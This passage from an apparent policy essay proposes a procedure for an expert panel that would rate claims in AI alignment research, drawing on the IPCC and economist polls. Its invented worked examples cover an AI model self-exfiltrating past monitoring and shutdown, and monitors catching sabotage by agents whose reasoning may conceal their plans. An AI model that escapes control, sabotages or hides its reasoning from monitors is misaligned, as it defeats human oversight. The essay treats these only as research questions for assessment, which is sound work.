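The argument has some force for AI. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, voted against the UN panel and has no obvious reason to accept its findings. But a role in approving the text might not have won it over, since it objected to the UN doing this work. Nobody knows how much of the IPCC's authority comes from line-by-line approval, because there is no similar climate panel without it to compare.

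Victor doubted that earlier conversations would have prevented the deletions, and thought governments with the power of approval would always use it to remove what was inconvenient. A panel could still involve governments but give them less power, for example by letting them propose questions and comment publicly on drafts, but not delete findings. Governments would probably be less committed to the assessment than if they had full approval, but this would protect the findings that matter most to a regulator, which are often the ones that some government would like to remove.

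Excluding company researchers would be more damaging. They know which experiments failed, how training has changed since the last published paper and whether a test resembles the way customers use a model. The IPCC can keep an author who has an unresolved conflict of interest if that person makes a unique contribution and the conflict is manageable, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. An alignment panel could similarly have a company researcher explain the evidence and answer questions, then leave the rating to members with no stake in the company.

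## What procedure would suit alignment research?

Excluding people with a stake from the rating solves only one of a designer's problems. Someone still has to choose the claims, find the raters, show them opposing arguments and publish the results before they go out of date. Three existing proposals for assessing AI cover some of these tasks, and a panel of economists has carried out others since 2011.

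### Three proposals

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to try several inexpensive pilots. A standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special paper track would invite surveys of researchers' views and analyses that combine conflicting results. The conference would also host a public debate and survey researchers before and after it.

The debate would be easy to run, but its result would be hard to interpret, because a ten-point shift in opinion could mean that people learned something or only that one speaker was better. The paper track would do more for alignment, because it would reward work that, according to Bommasani, AI researchers value less than new findings. Bommasani also suggests starting with two narrow subjects: which tests of AI models deserve trust, and how a law should decide which models it covers, for example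 by the amount of computing used to train them. People who disagree completely about the danger from AI could make progress on both.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out a process for governments. It came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative while states were still negotiating the panel. Independent experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 states would approve it by a two-thirds vote. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would also require a two-thirds vote.

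Under the Oxford plan, if all 40 states voted, 14 could keep a sentence that the rest wanted to remove. At the IPCC's 2014 meeting in Berlin, by contrast, a handful of governments got four figures deleted because the rules required consensus. The drawback of the Oxford plan is that 27 states could rewrite a finding over the experts' objections, whereas IPCC authors can reject a change that contradicts their report. The UN gave governments no power to delete or rewrite findings.

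The plan makes less allowance for dissenting scientists. The experts would follow a norm of including "all credible positions", but they would have to reach consensus on the annual report. Somebody would also have to decide which positions were credible. An advisory council of AI companies could add a footnote only if its members were unanimous.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that no single body can do everything. Including more countries slows the process. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards up but excludes the newest information, much of which companies hold privately. The paper proposes two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with member states over several years, and independent scientists outside the UN would assess the risks of advanced AI every year.

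Bommasani worries that parallel efforts would fragment the field, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is a single consensus that governments will accept. But if the aim is to find out where researchers disagree, a second process is useful because it can reveal mistakes in the first. Pouget and colleagues' division of labour would also leave the UN to win over governments, so a small alignment assessment could stay technical and quick.

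### What economists publish

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly asks more than 80 American and European economists whether they agree with short statements about policy. It publishes each economist's name, vote, confidence and any comment. The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, reported that two economists who studied the answers found significant consensus on many issues. Publishing individual votes therefore doesn't have to make a profession look more divided than it is.

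In one poll, the American panel was asked whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Of the 45 members the Clark Center lists, 41 answered and 15 added a comment. Several commenters objected to the measure. Erik Hurst and James Stock thought displaced workers would be more likely to leave the labour force, and so not be counted as unemployed. Daron Acemoglu said the outcome depended on choices made by AI companies. Neither point would appear in a table of votes, and because comments were optional, nobody knows how many of the other 26 respondents had similar doubts.

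The confidence scores are harder to interpret. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton voted "uncertain", with a confidence of 7, on whether matching other countries' trade barriers would substantially reduce the US trade deficit. He may have been sure that the evidence was balanced or sure that nobody could know. A probability with a short reason would have been clearer. The Clark Center also shows results weighted by confidence. Such weighting would be unwise in alignment research, because the ice-sheet experts who gave the most precise answers were among the worst calibrated.

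The panel's membership would not suit alignment research well either. According to the panel's own account, quoted by the blog Adam Smith, Esq., the organisers wanted a mix of political views, ages and regions, but every member is a senior professor at an elite American university. Most respondents to AE Studio's alignment survey were under 30. Senior professors also have secure jobs, so they risk little by publishing an unpopular vote, while an engineer at an AI company could damage their career by doing so. An alignment panel could publish names by default but let members use a permanent code instead, so that readers could follow an anonymous member's record from year to year.

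### The procedure

The following sequence combines the most useful parts of these methods. The durations are rough estimates, and nobody has yet run the whole sequence.

| Step | Weeks | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Write narrow claims with agreed definitions | 3 | Common practice, though rarely with a separate group of question writers |
| Sample experts by group | 3 | Tested |
| Collect private answers and reasons | 2 | Tested |
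| Have opposed members draft each side's best case | 2 | Tested only in small projects |
| Collect private answers again | 1 | Tested |
| Publish distributions, cruxes and dissent notes | 2 | Each part tested, but not together |
| Update on a schedule and after major results | Every six months, or sooner | Schedules tested, agreed triggers untested |

**Writing the claims.** The question writers, who are not on the panel, turn a topic such as "monitoring" into claims that name the systems, the date and the measurement that would settle them. Loose adjectives need fixed definitions, and numbers are safer still. Since 2022 the Clark Center has called an effect "substantial" only if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, but two economists could still disagree about whether an effect qualifies. The writers then ask two people with opposite views what result they would count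 as a yes, and rewrite the claim if the answers differ. Some important arguments will never fit this format, but they should still get an entry that gives the main positions and reasons without probabilities.

**Choosing the experts.** *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of respondents instead of pooling everyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveyed 401 ordinary people, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records. An alignment panel could have 20 alignment researchers from outside AI companies, 20 from inside them and 20 other machine learning researchers, all drawn at random from published lists. When Saeri and colleagues invited people directly, about one in five completed the survey, so filling 60 places might take 300 invitations. The company group's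 answers would appear in the results but would not count towards the verdict.

A group of 20 that splits evenly could easily have split 14 to 6 if different members had been drawn, so the panel should publish counts rather than percentages of members. A random draw may also miss a minority school of thought. The organisers could invite people from that school to help write its case without giving them a vote.

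**First answers.** Every member receives the same file of evidence and answers alone. For each claim, they give a probability, a reason and the standard of evidence they applied, or say that the claim is unclear. Requiring a written reason with every estimate, as Murray and colleagues did, avoids the economists' problem of missing comments.

The file will sometimes contain evidence that readers can't see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. But METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An alignment panel should insist on the same terms, so that readers know which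 findings depend on evidence they can't check.

If the first answers are divided, two members from each end of the range write a page making the best case for their side. Each pair must also summarise the other page in a way its writers accept. The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did something similar on their calls, and ended up understanding each other well. But there were only 22 of them, and nobody has tested whether such pages improve the judgement of a larger panel. A well-written page might persuade people because of its style. The organisers could test the pages' effect by giving them to a random half of the panel and only a chart of the answers to the other half.

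Members then answer a second time, again in private, and nobody has to change their answer. The panel stops after this round whether or not the answers have converged. The organisers compare the two rounds using only the people who completed both, so that a shift caused by dropouts isn't mistaken for members changing their minds.

The panel needs to define agreement before it sees any answers. One option is to sort probabilities into six bands (below 1%, 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–50%, 50–80% and above 80%) and report agreement only if at least 15 of the 20 members in each voting group give answers in the same two neighbouring bands. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that a purely numerical threshold can suppress dissent or misrepresent partial agreement, and adds categories for "conditional" and "divergent" results. The "conditional" category would be especially useful in alignment,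 where people often agree about what a method would do if some assumption held.

Any member can attach a dissent note of up to 100 words. The member must identify the number or phrase they reject and give a reason. The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report shows why this is needed. The Irish representative added a short dissent which, according to Pouget and colleagues, expressed concern that the report's tone was "excessively negative". Readers could not tell from this which finding the representative thought was wrong, or by how much.

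**Updating.** Every entry has an expiry date, after which readers should no longer treat it as current. Before publishing an entry, panel members name the results that would change their answers, and the panel reopens the entry if one of those results appears. Morse and colleagues proposed six-monthly reports from working groups, with special reports on urgent topics.

### A threat model on the page

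The example below concerns an AI model that escapes its developer's control. The claim is that before 2030 a leading developer's model will try to copy itself to outside servers without being told to, that the developer's monitoring will fail to stop it, and that people will fail to shut down every copy within 30 days. The numbers are invented. Each percentage is a median, conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

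| | Independent alignment researchers | Company alignment researchers | Other machine learning researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model tries to copy itself | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Monitoring fails to stop it | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Some copy survives for 30 days | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| All three | 12% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Members below 1% | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Members at 1–5% | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Members at 5–20% | 7 | 4 | 2 |
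| Members at 20–50% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

For simplicity, this example uses medians whose product equals the value in the fourth row. Real medians usually won't, so the organisers should multiply each member's own answers first, then take the median of the products.

The independent researchers' overall figure is 15 times that of the other machine learning researchers, which is the product of the gaps at the three steps (1.5 × 1.25 × 8). On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the last step accounts for 77% of the difference. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used a related calculation on real forecasts and found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they expected different consequences from highly capable systems, and much less because they expected progress at different speeds.

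The published entry might look like this:

| | Invented entry, March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Finding | Divided. Group medians run from 0.8% to 12%. |
| Evidence | Limited. Researchers have seen models attempt parts of the sequence in tests, but nobody has seen all of it. |
| Main disagreement | Whether people could find and remove every copy. One side expects cloud companies to cooperate within days. The other expects a capable model to hide copies or pay for servers under false names. |
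| What would change minds | An exercise in which a government institute hides harmless programs on consenting companies' servers and others try to remove them. |
| Dissent | Two members reject the 30-day limit. They argue that a copy could do serious damage in an hour, so the claim understates the danger. |
| Expires | September 2027, or after any confirmed copying attempt outside a test. |

The median independent researcher might give the exercise a 50% chance of success, and expect success to lower their estimate from 12% to 6% and failure to raise it to 18%. The median researcher in the third group might give it a 90% chance, and expect success to lower their estimate from 0.8% to 0.6% and failure to raise it to 2.6%. The ratio between the two estimates would fall from 15 to 10 if the exercise succeeded, and to about 7 if it failed. These invented experts are more open to persuasion than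 the real ones in the adversarial collaboration, whose best crux was expected to remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

A regulator would learn from this entry that better shutdown procedures might be worth paying for even while researchers disagree about the probability. The dissenters also exposed a weakness in the claim, which the question writers could fix by adding a second claim about damage.

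### An alignment method on the page

One method the panel could consider is a monitoring system in which a second AI model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. Members would rate the claim that, in an independent test, the monitor will flag at least 90% of planted sabotage attempts and raise false alarms on no more than 1% of honest runs. They would rate it once for current models and once for models that can complete tasks ten times as long. The percentages are again invented medians.

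| | Independent alignment researchers | Company alignment researchers | Other machine learning researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current models, first answers | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Current models, second answers | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Members above 50% on second answers | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Stronger models' written reasoning will still reveal their plans | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Monitor passes if it does | 70% | 80% | 75% |
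| Monitor passes if it doesn't | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Monitor passes for stronger models | 34% | 62% | 51% |

The third group's estimate rose by 25 points because several members realised they had misread "flag" as "stop". A conventional survey would have recorded their lower initial estimate as scepticism.

For stronger models, the groups furthest apart differ by 28 points, but the groups nearly agree about how well the monitor would work under each condition. If the independent researchers adopted the company group's estimate of a 70% chance that written reasoning will remain revealing, their overall figure would rise from 34% to 52%. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about whether the models' written reasoning will remain revealing, which researchers can study separately.

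| | Invented entry, March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agreement that the monitor will probably pass with current models. Conditional agreement for stronger ones. |
| Evidence | Medium for current models, from six published tests, four of them by developers. Limited for stronger ones. |
| Unpublished evidence | The panel saw two tests it cannot describe. Leaving them out would not change the finding. |
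| Main disagreement | Whether stronger models' written reasoning will still reveal what they are planning. |
| What would change minds | Tests of whether monitors that see only actions do nearly as well as those that also see the reasoning. |
| Dissent | Three members would halve the figure for current models, because people plant sabotage in more obvious places than a model would choose. |
| Expires | June 2027, or when a developer releases a model that hides its reasoning. |

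An official who reads only the first row might conclude that monitoring is safe to rely on. The dissent note warns against this conclusion because the claim concerns planted sabotage. A summary for policymakers should present the row and the note together.

### Keeping up

According to Pouget and colleagues, an IPCC report typically takes five to seven years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the time horizons of AI models on largely software-related tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. If that pace lasted, a six-year assessment would span 20 doublings, compared with less than one for a 13-week assessment.

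The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is a reason for the claim about monitoring to define "stronger models" relative to current ones, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out in the comparison.

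Some entries will go out of date more slowly. In METR's latest tests, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models' evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas those from a year earlier were clearly below it. An entry on whether models can hack into a server might therefore need to expire after three months, while one on a conceptual argument could last a year.

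The main obstacle is probably the small number of researchers, not money. If 60 panel members each spent ten hours on a batch of six claims and charged $150 an hour, their time would cost $90,000. Staff might cost more. But O'Brien and colleagues found only 515 researchers to invite for their survey of the field, and a panel that meets every six months would repeatedly rely on the same few people. A standing panel like the economists' would reduce the need for recruitment, and replacing a third of its members each year would limit the influence of any one group.

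Language models can save much of the remaining time. In *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, Al Khourdajie (2025) notes that the IPCC cited about 60% of indexed climate studies in its first assessment but only 15% in its sixth. AI tools can search a large literature, screen out irrelevant papers and map the rest. Al Khourdajie warns that they can't adequately judge a study's quality or weigh conflicting findings. Models have improved greatly since the essay appeared in September 2025, but METR's results on judgement suggest that the warning still applies.

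A sensible division is to let models do work that people can check cheaply. They could:

- collect new papers and sort them by claim;
- point out ambiguous wording in draft questions;
- group members' reasons, with a link from each summary to the original words;
- warn the organisers when a new result might affect a published entry.

A simple check is for staff to read 50 papers that a model rejected. If they find no mistakes, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of the model's rejections are wrong.

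Panel members should decide the ratings, the probabilities and the final wording themselves rather than leave them to language models. Lorenz and Fritz cite an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. The models also come from companies whose methods the panel would be judging, so the organisers should use models from at least two developers even for clerical work.

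Other people will use AI to assess the same evidence whether or not the panel does. Buck and colleagues expect that groups with political agendas may produce "shadow versions" of IPCC reports, and ask whether the IPCC's authors should produce their own to explain where their judgement differs. An alignment panel could have a model draft a version of each entry with little effort. An editor could then check the passages where the model's draft disagrees with the members' text.

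### Signs of failure

The organisers should decide in advance what results would show that the process isn't working. The most direct check is to run it twice, by dividing the sampled experts at random into two panels with separate staff and giving both the same claims and evidence. Suppose each panel has 30 voting members whose answers typically lie 25 points from the average. Chance alone would rarely put the two averages more than 13 points apart, so a larger gap would suggest that the staff, the discussion or the drafting had changed the result. Close agreement would show that the process is repeatable, but both panels could still be wrong.

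A panel could print dissent notes and still misrepresent the people who wrote them. To prevent this, each minority member would read the passage that describes their position before publication and say in private whether they would sign it as a fair account of their view. If more than one in ten refused, the editors would have to rewrite the passage, and the organisers would publish the number of refusals.

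The procedure should test whether a question's wording affects the panel's estimates. Half the panel could estimate the chance that a monitor will flag at least 90% of sabotage attempts, and the other half the chance that it will flag fewer than 90%. The two averages should add up to about 100%. If they were 75% and 45%, the wording would account for a discrepancy of about 20 points, which is larger than many of the differences the panel would want to report.

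The experiment with the written cases would also test whether members were changing their answers only to match the group. If answers converged just as much among people who saw only a chart as among those who read the arguments, the arguments would have added little. The organisers could then drop the written cases and save two weeks.

Two other checks need more time. The first uses claims that can be settled within a year. If the panel gave each of ten such claims an 80% chance and only four came true, readers should discount its other numbers. The second uses the cruxes. When a result arrives that members said would change their minds, the organisers can return to them, and they should answer the original question again. A member who said they would move from 12% to 6% but stays at 12% may have a good reason. If most of the panel also fails to move, the published cruxes were not what members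 disagreed about.
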